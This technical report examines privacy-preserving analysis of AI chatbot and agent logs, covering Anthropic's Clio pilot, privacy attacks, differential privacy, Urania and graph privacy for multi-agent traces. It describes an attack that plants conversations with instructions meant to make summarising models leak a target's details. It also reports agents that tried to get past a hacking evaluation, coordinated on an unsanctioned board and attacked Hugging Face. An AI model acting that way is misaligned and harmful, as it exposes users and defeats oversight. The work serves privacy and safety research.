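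### The 2024 tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the clusters match what people talk about by using conversations whose topics they already knew. They had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy dropped to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the artificial chats.

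The test was easier than real use because each chat began from a single topic and Clio received the list of 20 topics in advance. Staff also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests. About 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

To audit privacy, the researchers followed 5,000 real conversations through the system. A model rated about 10% of the raw conversations 1 or 2 on the privacy scale. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no final cluster description scored below 4. The model had correctly rated 98% of 1,237 test examples. But it judged each text on its own, so the audit did not test what a reader with outside knowledge could work out.

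### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic believes its 2026 pilot was the first time outside researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The work began in February with three groups that Anthropic already knew. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude. The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save.

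Each group submitted a proposal and a configuration, which is the full list of facets and settings. Anthropic's researchers helped put the questions into a form the tool could handle. They screened proposals for legal risk but say they did not steer them towards flattering findings. The tool then ran each configuration on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The groups could read WildChat themselves, so they could compare the results with the conversations before the tool processed any Claude user's data. After a final round of changes, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the configurations by the standards they apply to the company's own research.

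Each full run used a new random sample of conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic sampled only from users on Free, Pro and Max plans, excluding Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after it.

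Anthropic staff then read every cluster name and description before passing the results on. The table shows how much they redacted or removed.

| Group | Sample | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

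Stanford's affected clusters were on average more than twice the size of its typical cluster, so the reviewers were not removing only rare kinds of conversation. The Oxford figures exclude one facet, which Anthropic deleted entirely because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results, could publish their findings, and received a reason for each redaction.

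Anthropic's account of the pilot reports early findings. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common but often useful, because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted.

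The Oxford group found that warmth from Claude correlated with positive feelings in users, and that refusals or disagreement correlated with pushback from them. The relations among states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of web browsing. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones.

All these findings depend on Claude's reading of the conversations. The 2024 accuracy figures cover only facets about topics, so they don't show how accurately Claude judges feelings or behaviour. The Oxford result is the most vulnerable to this problem, because if one model rates both Claude's warmth and the user's mood from the same text, a generally pleasant tone could raise both ratings and create some of the correlation. METR found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with known times from an earlier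 study of developers, which gives its measure some independent support.

Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. The main reason was probably not computing but the staff time spent on design meetings, legal reviews and reading every cluster, which doesn't get cheaper as models do. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would cost about $122 for a single facet. The pilot's computing bill was higher because it used many facets and Claude Code sessions can be long.

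### How well the privacy protections held

Anthropic gave the pilot's clusters and its threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to try to identify users or otherwise breach the threat model. According to Anthropic, the testers could do neither. They did trace one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept phrases specific to the project's software. Many unrelated people were using that software.

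This showed that distinctive wording can survive two rounds of summarising. It did not breach the threat model, because it did not connect the project with any identifiable person, small group or organisation. A minimum number of users offers limited protection, since a popular tool puts the same wording into thousands of conversations. Anthropic thinks a private tool is very unlikely to surface this way, partly because the pilot excluded business customers. A study of business agents would not have that protection, and a company's in-house software might leave its wording in the traces of hundreds of employees.

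Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, change how Claude writes descriptions so they copy fewer distinctive phrases, and try the testers' method on future releases before publishing them. Higher minimums will also remove rare patterns, which may include many failures between agents.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much cluster descriptions can reveal when they copy wording from conversations. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted canaries in about 60% of them. Canaries are unique strings, here including made-up email addresses and phone numbers, that show a leak if they appear in the published output. Mehta then grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each one by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) had descriptions that leaked at least one.

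Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked, because each description quoted only a few conversations. Most people in the dataset were therefore not exposed, but nearly every cluster description exposed someone. Large clusters are no safer in this respect, because their descriptions can still quote an individual.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and deleted strings that looked like contact details or canaries. No canary leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The lack of leaks is weaker evidence than it appears, because the filter was designed to recognise canaries. Mehta also did not test the two defences separately. Anthropic Insights paraphrases instead of quoting, so the 96.2% does not apply to it, but the result is a reason not to add sample quotations to make clusters more informative.

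*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) poses a stronger challenge. The researchers ran a local copy of Clio and simulated an attacker who knows a few facts about a target and plants conversations in the data. The planted conversations resemble the target's closely enough to join its cluster, and contain instructions meant to make the models reveal the target's details. The targets were 100 artificial medical chats added to 1,000 real chats from WildChat.

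With Claude models running the pipeline, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom identified the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the same facts without Clio's output. A more cautious version of the attack answered in only 17% of cases but was right every time. Larger samples offered more protection. Among 100,000 chats, the cautious attack worked on 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

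The model-based privacy check flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues' attack had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score, with the explanation that ages, genders and symptoms are ordinary details. Such details can still identify someone in combination, as they can when names are masked.

Anthropic and Annamalai and colleagues disagree about whether anyone could carry out the attack on the live system. In its threat model, Anthropic treats planting conversations as impractical, partly because an attacker would not know the study's question. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers given access would know the question, and that malicious actors already send AI companies very large numbers of conversations.

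Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000, and each cluster must contain at least 50 conversations. An attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled. Sampling therefore protects a particular person well, and better than the privacy check does. The protection is weaker if a study samples half of all traces of a rare activity, such as agents sharing files across companies. A company can prevent planting altogether by sampling from a period that ended before any outsider proposed the study.

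Annamalai and colleagues conclude that only a formal guarantee would be enough, such as the one in Urania, a similar system that adds random noise.

### How results go wrong

Privacy restrictions prevent anyone from reading the conversations to check whether a cluster describes them accurately. Anthropic gave the pilot groups guidance on the most common errors.

One error comes from facet questions that don't allow "nothing notable" as an answer. If the question is what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, however small. In Anthropic's example, the facet is users' attitudes to running, and Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting down. A reader can suspect this error when nearly every conversation is reported to have a problem and no cluster is labeled "nothing notable".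 Anthropic recommends including such an option, or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

A "nothing notable" option helps, but rare problems are still hard to count. Suppose 1% of 250,000 conversations contain a real problem, and Claude finds all of those but also reports a problem in 5% of the ordinary ones. Claude would report problems in 14,875 conversations, of which 2,500 would be real. A researcher who looked only at the clusters would overestimate the rate about sixfold.

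Descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm. Anthropic prompts Claude to describe harmful topics without hesitation and to slightly prefer cluster names that make harmful behaviour clear. This helps to find abuse, but "legal guidance" can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy". The most worrying conversations in a cluster also tend to shape its name, so a typical conversation may be milder than the name suggests. Loaded adjectives are a sign of exaggeration, and it is useful to compare the description with a neutral count of what happened.

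Cluster sizes are less stable than they appear. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, because Claude words its answers differently and there is often no single best place to draw a boundary. A run may split one topic across several clusters or combine several small topics into one. Anthropic also merges clusters that would otherwise fall below the minimums, so a released cluster can contain unrelated activities. A company could show how much the sizes vary by running the analysis twice and releasing both sets.

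Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to explore what each category contains. OpenAI's system uses only fixed categories. Annamalai and colleagues report that its five classifiers assign labels from lists of up to 333, and that OpenAI publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users. Fixed labels are easier to count than clusters and can't contain a user's words, but researchers can't use them to discover kinds of behaviour that aren't already on the list.

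The WildChat rehearsal exposed some bad questions but not all. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic's own staff refine a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude data because each new set of results would have needed its own privacy review.

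As a further check, based on the 2024 test, a company could mix artificial conversations with known properties into the real sample and tell researchers how many the tool classified correctly. For agent studies, it would also need a better rehearsal set than WildChat, which consists of chats and has no sub-agents or hand-offs to count. Public agent logs, such as the GitHub workflows in *GH-AWTrace*, would be closer to the real task.

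### What clustering does to interaction structure

In the invoice case, agent A asked B and C to check a debt, C copied B's mistake from a shared notes file, and A took their agreement as confirmation. If a company ran the three traces through the pipeline, the pipeline might put A's in a cluster about paying suppliers and B's and C's in one about reconciling accounts. Nothing in the release would show that the three traces came from the same case.

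This loss occurs because k-means groups records by similarity, and agents that work together often do different things. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may exchange hundreds of messages and still end up in separate clusters, while two agents that have never interacted may share a cluster because they do the same job. Each trace also gets only one cluster for each open-ended facet, even if it covers several activities. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span more than one topic. Long agent runs may do so more often.

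The pilot's sampling also removed links between conversations. Each study drew its own random sample of single conversations, so two linked conversations would rarely both be included, and researchers could not follow an account from one study to the next.

A company can preserve more of the order of records and the links between them inside its own systems, without releasing the records. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, Anthropic (2026) samples conversations every day, which lets it study daily and hourly patterns. It has also used its privacy-preserving system to link people's survey answers to their use of Claude internally, publishing only the combined results. A company could do the same with the records of two agents.

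### Counting structure inside each trace

A partial remedy is to measure each trace's structure before discarding the trace. Anthropic Insights already lets researchers specify facets that a program computes, such as the number of human messages. A program could also count how many sub-agents an agent launched, how many times it handed work to another agent, how many of those agents replied, and how often it repeated the same tool call. The company would release only aggregate figures, such as the shares of traces with no sub-agents, one to five, and more than five.

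Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies a similar idea to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It finds that people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject get more work from Claude for each instruction. Anthropic was able to report both findings without releasing any sessions.

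Such tallies can be estimated from a random sample because each trace can be counted without looking at the others. If 1% of the traces in a random sample of 250,000 contain a stalled hand-off, the margin of error is about 0.04 percentage points, provided the traces are independent. The margin grows if a few accounts produce most of the traces, so a company should also report the number of accounts. Tallies from before and after a new model's release would be enough to show that stalled hand-offs had doubled.

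In the invoice case, counts based on single traces would be correct but would not reveal the failure. A's trace would count as a success, with two hand-offs, two replies and matching answers. C's trace would add one to the number of agents that read a shared file before replying.

Suppose a company counts 1,000 episodes in which an agent asked two others to check something. In 300 the answers agreed, and in 100 one checker had read the other's notes. If the company releases only these totals, researchers can't tell how many episodes fall in both groups. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the share of agreements that were not independent could be anywhere from zero to a third. The company could settle this by joining the traces of each episode internally, counting the overlap, and giving researchers only that one additional number.

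To do this, the company has to sample whole episodes and record which traces belong to each. It also has to decide how to count a loop. If A passes work to B, B to C and C back to A, and every hand-off starts a new trace, each trace contains one ordinary hand-off, and the loop is visible only when the traces are joined into an episode.

| Feature | Cluster descriptions | Tallies from single traces | Tallies from joined episodes |
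| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links | None | Number of hand-offs | How often a chosen pattern of links occurs |
| Order | The sampling period | Whether an agent read a file before replying | Whether one agent wrote the error before another read it |
| Shared channels | A mention, if many traces have it | Whether an agent used a shared file | Whether two agents used the same file |
| Ownership | A minimum number of accounts | A minimum number of accounts | Whether linked agents had the same account holder |
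| Content | A general description | Labels such as "answers agree" | Labels that compare what two agents wrote |

Numbers don't contain users' words, which removes the danger that CanaryBench measured, but they can still identify people. If a company reports that the largest run launched 4,812 sub-agents, the customer's cloud provider may know whose run it was. Broad ranges such as "more than 100" are safer. Readers may also be able to work out suppressed numbers from the published ones. In Anthropic's example, a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration.

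Combining many facets makes the groups too small to release. Five structural facets with four ranges each give 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 250,000 traces has an average of about 244 per combination. If the researcher also separates the traces into 100 topics, the average falls to 2.4, and most combinations drop below any reasonable minimum group size. Rare patterns are also lost, since a failure that affects one trace in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in the sample, and a minimum of 50 would remove it.

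Researchers also have to know what to count. Someone who had not thought of the notes file would not ask how many agents read one. Clusters are better for discovering unexpected kinds of activity, and they can suggest what to count next. For example, a cluster about agents reconciling accounts might prompt a researcher to ask how often such agents share files. Under the pilot's rules, each new question would require another review.

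### Finding coordinated accounts

Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety staff use the tool with fewer restrictions. For this work, the company turns off the minimum thresholds and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. These staff can also analyse some traffic from API customers.

In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, spread across many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to produce sexual role-play. Simple text matching would have missed the formats used in several of the schemes Clio found, but the conversations were similar enough in meaning for Clio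 to group them.

These cases show that clusters can help uncover coordination, but only as a first step. Thousands of students revising for the same exam would also produce a large cluster of similar requests from separate accounts. To distinguish coordination from coincidence, staff had to examine the accounts and sometimes read conversations. A researcher with the privacy-protected version might see the keyword cluster, if it was large enough, but could not investigate further.

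The method also works best when coordinated accounts behave alike. It would be less likely to find two agents that collude while playing different roles, or a scheme that spreads requests across several companies' models. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a pattern is absent. They keep the exact number of clusters secret because it could show abusers how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

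A company could still let outside researchers flag suspicious clusters for its staff to investigate, since only the company could examine the accounts involved. The staff would report how many accounts were connected and how, and the researchers would have to trust that report. When a study reveals violations of its rules, Anthropic already shares the aggregated results with its Safeguards team, which enforces those rules.

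## Adding differential privacy

The safeguards in Anthropic Insights work only if models follow their instructions, which is why Annamalai and colleagues want a formal guarantee. Differential privacy provides one by requiring the procedure behind a release to produce each possible result with nearly the same probability whether or not any one record is in the data. The EDPB's test for inference makes a similar comparison for one person's records, whereas differential privacy covers every possible record, including those nobody has tested.

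### The definition

Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the largest factor, e^ε, by which one record can change the probability of any result. Delta (δ) allows a small additional change in probability beyond that factor. *N2E* (Hu, Ding and Dong, 2025), a paper on private graph analysis, gives 0.1 to 10 as the usual range for ε and says δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of nodes.

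The factor also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the bookkeeper's trace is in the data. If δ is zero, reading the release can raise that belief no further than this:

| ε | Largest factor | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

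These are worst-case limits, and a real release may reveal much less. A large ε means only that the guarantee is too weak to rule out a leak.

Differential privacy protects only what a single record adds to the dataset. It protects a customer's contract price if that price appears in one record. It does not protect the AI company's standing instructions, which may appear in every conversation and so would still be in the data if any one conversation were removed.

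### One noisy count

How much noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that adding or removing one record could change it:

Δ = max |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f is the calculation, and the maximum runs over all possible pairs of datasets that differ by one record, not just the data at hand. A count of traces has a sensitivity of 1. The Laplace mechanism computes the true answer and adds a random number z, drawn with the probability density

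p(z) = (ε / 2Δ) · e^(−ε|z|/Δ)

The average size of this noise is Δ/ε, and 95% of the time it is no larger than about 3Δ/ε.

Suppose 412 traces show a checking agent reading another agent's notes before giving its own answer. With ε = 0.5, the average size of the noise is 2. If the noise happens to be −3, the company publishes 409. Without the bookkeeper's trace, the true count would have been 411, and a result of 409 would have been e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. The ratio can't be larger for any published number, because the two true counts differ by only 1.

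The published count is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. An error of 6 hardly matters for a count of 412, but it would obscure a count of 4. The noise is the same size whether the sample has a thousand traces or a million, so differential privacy distorts rare patterns proportionally more than common ones. In the earlier example of five structural facets and 100 topics, the average group had 2.4 traces, so most of the published numbers would be noise.

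### How the cost adds up

A company rarely publishes just one number. When the same trace enters several counts, their ε values add up, a rule called composition, so ten counts with ε = 0.5 each have a combined guarantee of ε = 5. If the counts cover separate groups and each trace belongs to only one, as in a tally by topic, ε for the whole tally is no higher than for a single count. Further calculations on a private result don't increase ε, as long as they don't go back to the data.

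Group privacy concerns people who have more than one record. Suppose an account holder has k traces. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of k steps, and each step can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε. The whole chain can therefore change it by

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

A guarantee of ε for one record is only a guarantee of kε for k records. At ε = 0.5 per trace, an account holder with 20 traces has a guarantee of ε = 10, which is close to no guarantee. The noise is the same, but 20 traces can change the result more than one can.

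### Urania, step by step

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to descriptions of chatbot conversations. The system, built at Google, produces clusters with short descriptions, much like Clio, but the model that writes the descriptions is never given the conversations or even summaries of them.

1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence of up to 20 words, and another model turns the sentence into an embedding.
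2. A private version of k-means finds cluster centres. It publishes only the centres, because a list of which conversation went where would reveal individual records. Inside the system, each conversation goes to its nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent. One conversation can change five counts, so the noise is five times what a single count would need.
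5. A language model writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone.

The keyword list needs protection too, since a word that only one person used could identify them. In one version, a model suggests keywords for every conversation, and the system keeps only those whose noisy count passes a threshold. A model then shortens the list. Another version builds the list from WildChat, which is already public, so this step reveals nothing about the private conversations.

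This design blocks the attack on Clio in which an attacker plants conversations containing instructions for the summarising model to repeat a target's details. An attacker can still plant conversations and push keywords up the list, but the target's own conversation can add at most five words from a list fixed beforehand.

### What the noise did to the descriptions

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared it with Simple-Clio, a pipeline they wrote because Clio's code was not public. They treated Simple-Clio's topics as the ground truth and measured how many of them Urania's descriptions also covered. The total ε below includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

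| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | No noise | None | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the strictest setting allows a factor of 148, yet it lost over 90% of the topics. Private clustering caused most of the damage. As the noise grew, the algorithm put many centres where there were no conversations, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared first. This matters a great deal for safety research because unusual behaviour is likely to be in small clusters.

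Language models acting as judges, however, preferred Urania's descriptions to Simple-Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when a model scored each description separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Urania put one conversation, in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", while Simple-Clio put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the loss of detail more than the models did.

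The Urania paper also reports a test for leaks. The researchers wrote 100 artificial conversations, including one about a sensitive health matter, and ran each pipeline with and without that conversation. A simple detector then checked each run's output for a description close in meaning to the sensitive conversation. The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a run with the conversation above a run without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio and 0.53 against Urania.

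This is weak evidence that Urania leaks less. With 200 runs, half of them including the sensitive conversation, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04. The attack barely worked on the unprotected system, which left little room to measure any benefit from protection. The test also used ε = 21, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to 1.3 billion. Any protection in practice probably came more from the short list of general keywords than from the noise.

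### From one conversation to one user

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes ε more loosely as a limit on "any single user's contributions", but the proof covers a user only if that user has one conversation. Liu and colleagues list user-level protection as an open problem.

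Google has since moved Urania towards practical use. In June 2026, Mikhail Pravilov gave a talk to privacy engineers on its applications, limitations and operational challenges (Pravilov (2026), *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*). In November, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reported in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* on using Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters, dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. All the statistics together have ε ≤ 0.04, with δ = 0.

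That is over a hundred times smaller than the strictest setting in the 2025 tests, and it needs some explaining. If a total of 0.04 were split evenly over 21 questions, the average noise in each count would be 525 conversations, while the average cluster has about 2,600. The results would be close to useless. Random sampling probably makes up most of the difference. If nobody outside knows which conversations the company drew, each one also has the protection of perhaps not being in the sample. When each conversation has probability q of being drawn and the analysis of the sample has ε, the guarantee for the full collection is

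ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

An analysis with ε = 1 on a secret 2% sample has ε′ ≈ 0.034.

At an epsilon of 0.04 per conversation, someone with 25 conversations in the period has a total epsilon of 1, which is a strong guarantee. A business with 2,500 conversations has a total of 100, which gives practically no protection. The method therefore suits ordinary consumers better than heavy users of agents.

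The study produced readable findings. In the clusters about social media trends, nearly 80% of conversations asked for people in the picture, and users started again with a full new prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not read conversations to check the labels, and regard the results as directional. They also could not see whether a user later opened another conversation on the same subject. In agent records, the same limitation would hide every hand-off that starts a new trace.

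### Private tables and the order of events

Clusters are poorly suited to answering precise questions. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions that analysts want answered. A model works out which attributes the questions need, such as the user's task and the format requested. The system then builds a tree of categories for each attribute. It keeps categories from the data if their noisy counts pass a threshold, and a model fills in likely ones that the threshold removed. Finally, the system takes noisy measurements of how often categories occur together and generates an artificial table with similar frequencies.

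At ε = 1, 5 and 10, an AI agent working from SHIP's table correctly answered between 53% and 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 6% to 7% when it used Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP because SHIP was built for such questions, while Urania is meant for exploration, and because the reference answers used the same three-level category trees as SHIP. SHIP did best at ε = 1, the strictest setting, so differences of a few points between settings mean little. *CALLIOPE*, another system from 2026, does not use embeddings.

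SHIP failed to find the most common complete paths through conversations that Chen and colleagues created to move through several topics, a task that matters for agents. Even at ε = 10, the table contained too many short paths and lost the long ones. This happens because ten kinds of step can form 100,000 different five-step sequences, and almost all of them are too rare to pass a threshold, even when their parts are common.

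A company could instead publish noisy counts of pairs of consecutive steps, since there are only 100 possible pairs. Researchers would learn that "reads shared file" often comes just before "reports answer", but not whether several such pairs came from the same run. A long run also contains many pairs, so the company would have to count each kind of pair at most once per run, or add much more noise. If researchers already know which sequence they are looking for, the company would do better to check each trace for it internally and publish a single noisy count of the traces that contain it.

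### Hiding a link or hiding an agent

In a table, each row belongs to someone. In an interaction graph, a link belongs to both its ends, so removing one record could mean two things. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing Graphs with Node Differential Privacy*, distinguish them:

- Under edge-level privacy, x and x′ are graphs that differ by one link. The guarantee hides whether two particular agents had an exchange.
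- Under node-level privacy, x and x′ differ by one node together with all its links. The guarantee hides whether a particular agent was there at all.

A July 2026 incident gives a realistic size for an example. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get past a hacking evaluation, so their logs are test records rather than production data, but a customer's agents could form a graph just as large.

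Suppose researchers want to know how many pairs of agents had an exchange, and how many triangles there were, meaning groups of three in which every pair had one. Triangles are a simple sign of a tightly connected group. Adding or removing one link changes the number of links by 1. That link could form a triangle with each of the other 1,198 agents. Removing an agent could remove 1,199 links, and one triangle for every pair among the other 1,199 agents, which is

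1,199 × 1,198 / 2 = 718,201

The last column shows the error that the noise stays within 95% of the time when ε = 1.

| Result | What the guarantee hides | Sensitivity | Error at ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of links | One link | 1 | 3 |
| Number of links | One agent | 1,199 | About 3,600 |
| Number of triangles | One link | 1,198 | About 3,600 |
| Number of triangles | One agent | 718,201 | About 2.2 million |

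Whether these errors matter depends on how dense the graph is. If each agent had exchanges with 20 others, there would be 12,000 links. With 40,000 triangles in that graph, node-level noise would change the link count by up to 30% and make the triangle count useless. But if every agent had read every other agent's posts, there would be 719,400 links and about 287 million triangles, and the same noise would be less than 1% of either count. Node-level privacy can therefore reveal a swarm in which all the agents communicate with each other, but it hides the sparser structures that are more typical of delegated work.

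The number of messages is harder still because one agent could send any number of them, whereas a link either exists or doesn't. The sensitivity of the message count therefore has no upper limit until the company sets one.

### Capping links removes the hubs

The usual way to reduce node-level noise is to cap the number of links each agent can have before counting. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe this as projecting the graph onto the set of graphs whose nodes all stay below some maximum number of links. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (Raskhodnikova, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that if no agent has more than D links, the error in the number of links is of order D/ε. With a cap of 20 and ε = 1, the error would be a few dozen instead of a few thousand.

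Hu and colleagues show that deleting every agent that exceeds the cap can increase sensitivity. Suppose the cap is 20 links and 1,199 agents have exactly 20 each, for a total of 11,990 links. If a new agent links to all of them, every agent exceeds the cap and the rule deletes the whole graph. One agent has then changed the count by 11,990, which is ten times the sensitivity without a cap. A more stable method adds links one at a time in a fixed order and keeps a link only if both its agents are still below the cap.

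Whichever rule the company uses, the cap removes the most links from the agents that have the most. Suppose one agent gave instructions to 700 others. A cap of 20 would remove at least 680 of its links, making it look like any other busy agent. Hammond and colleagues want central nodes monitored because so much can pass through them, but the cap removes the links that make a node central.

Node-level privacy hides a single hub, such as the coordinator, no matter which method is used. A graph with the coordinator and a graph without it differ by one node, so every published result must be nearly as likely in either case. A group of hubs is easier to detect because the guarantee weakens to tε for t nodes. Ten coordinators at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of 10, so a suitable statistic could reveal that there were several, though not which agents they were.

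### Methods that need less noise

Two recent advances reduce the noise without changing that limit. Most earlier methods required someone to guess a cap in advance. Guessing too high added unnecessary noise, and guessing too low lost many links. Hu and colleagues' N2E chooses the cap privately from the data, so the noise depends on how many links agents actually have rather than how many they could have. In their experiments, the error was up to 2.5 times smaller than with the best earlier methods for the number of links, and up to 80 times smaller for the distribution of links (how many agents have one link, two links and so on).

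A more accurate distribution of links would help safety researchers see, for example, that agents had begun to contact twice as many others after a new model's release. But N2E chooses a cap that only a few nodes exceed (roughly 1/ε nodes, up to a slowly growing factor), and in a graph of agents those nodes are the hubs.

Raskhodnikova and colleagues study the case in which nobody holds the whole graph. Each node has only its own links and adds noise before reporting, so no central party has to be trusted. They prove that the error in the number of links must then be at least of order n/ε, where n is the number of nodes, even if each node has only a few links. For 1,200 agents with at most 20 links each and ε = 1, the error is of order 1,200 instead of 20. The error is larger because a node has no record of how many links its neighbours have already used, so it cannot apply the stable capping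 rule on its own.

Hubs are difficult here too. Raskhodnikova and colleagues compare graphs in which t nodes are linked to every other node with graphs in which every node has t links. If each node reports only a noisy count of its links, the two can be told apart only if t is at least of order √n/ε. For n = 1,200 agents and ε = 1, that is about 35 hubs, ignoring constant factors. Methods that use each node's full list of links can tell the graphs apart with a number of hubs that does not grow with n but rises steeply as ε falls.

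Two AI companies that each hold one side of an exchange fall between these cases. Each sees the links among its own customers' agents and could cap them centrally, but neither can do so for links between its customers' agents and the other company's. Estimates for those links will have the larger error unless the companies pool their records somewhere they both trust.

Some graph statistics lose little accuracy under differential privacy. If every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked, the privacy noise in an estimate of that probability is much smaller than the uncertainty from observing only one graph. With 1,200 agents and ε = 1, the noise adds around 3% to that uncertainty, again ignoring constants. The noise can be this small because no agent stands out in such a graph, which is seldom true when one agent delegates to others.

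### Choosing the unit of privacy

The graph literature mostly assumes that each node is a person. When nodes are agents, protecting each one separately may not protect any person, because one account holder can have many agents. If the guarantee for one agent is ε = 0.1, the guarantee for an account holder with 700 agents is ε = 70. The table compares the possible units of protection.

| Unit | What the guarantee hides | Who remains exposed |
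| --- | --- | --- |
| One link | Whether two agents had an exchange | An agent with many links |
| One trace or conversation | One run or one chat | An account holder with many runs |
| One agent | The agent and all its links | An account holder with many agents |
| One episode | A whole case, with every trace in it | An account holder with many cases |
| One account holder | Everything their agents did | Someone mentioned in many accounts |

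Using the episode as the privacy unit is an attractive compromise for research, because it hides each case but still reveals patterns that recur in one customer's work. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis*, a 2020 survey, lists a similar idea called partition privacy, in which the unit is a separate piece of the graph. But a customer's secrets rarely appear in only one episode. The wholesaler's contract price, for example, would appear every time an agent checked an invoice from that supplier.

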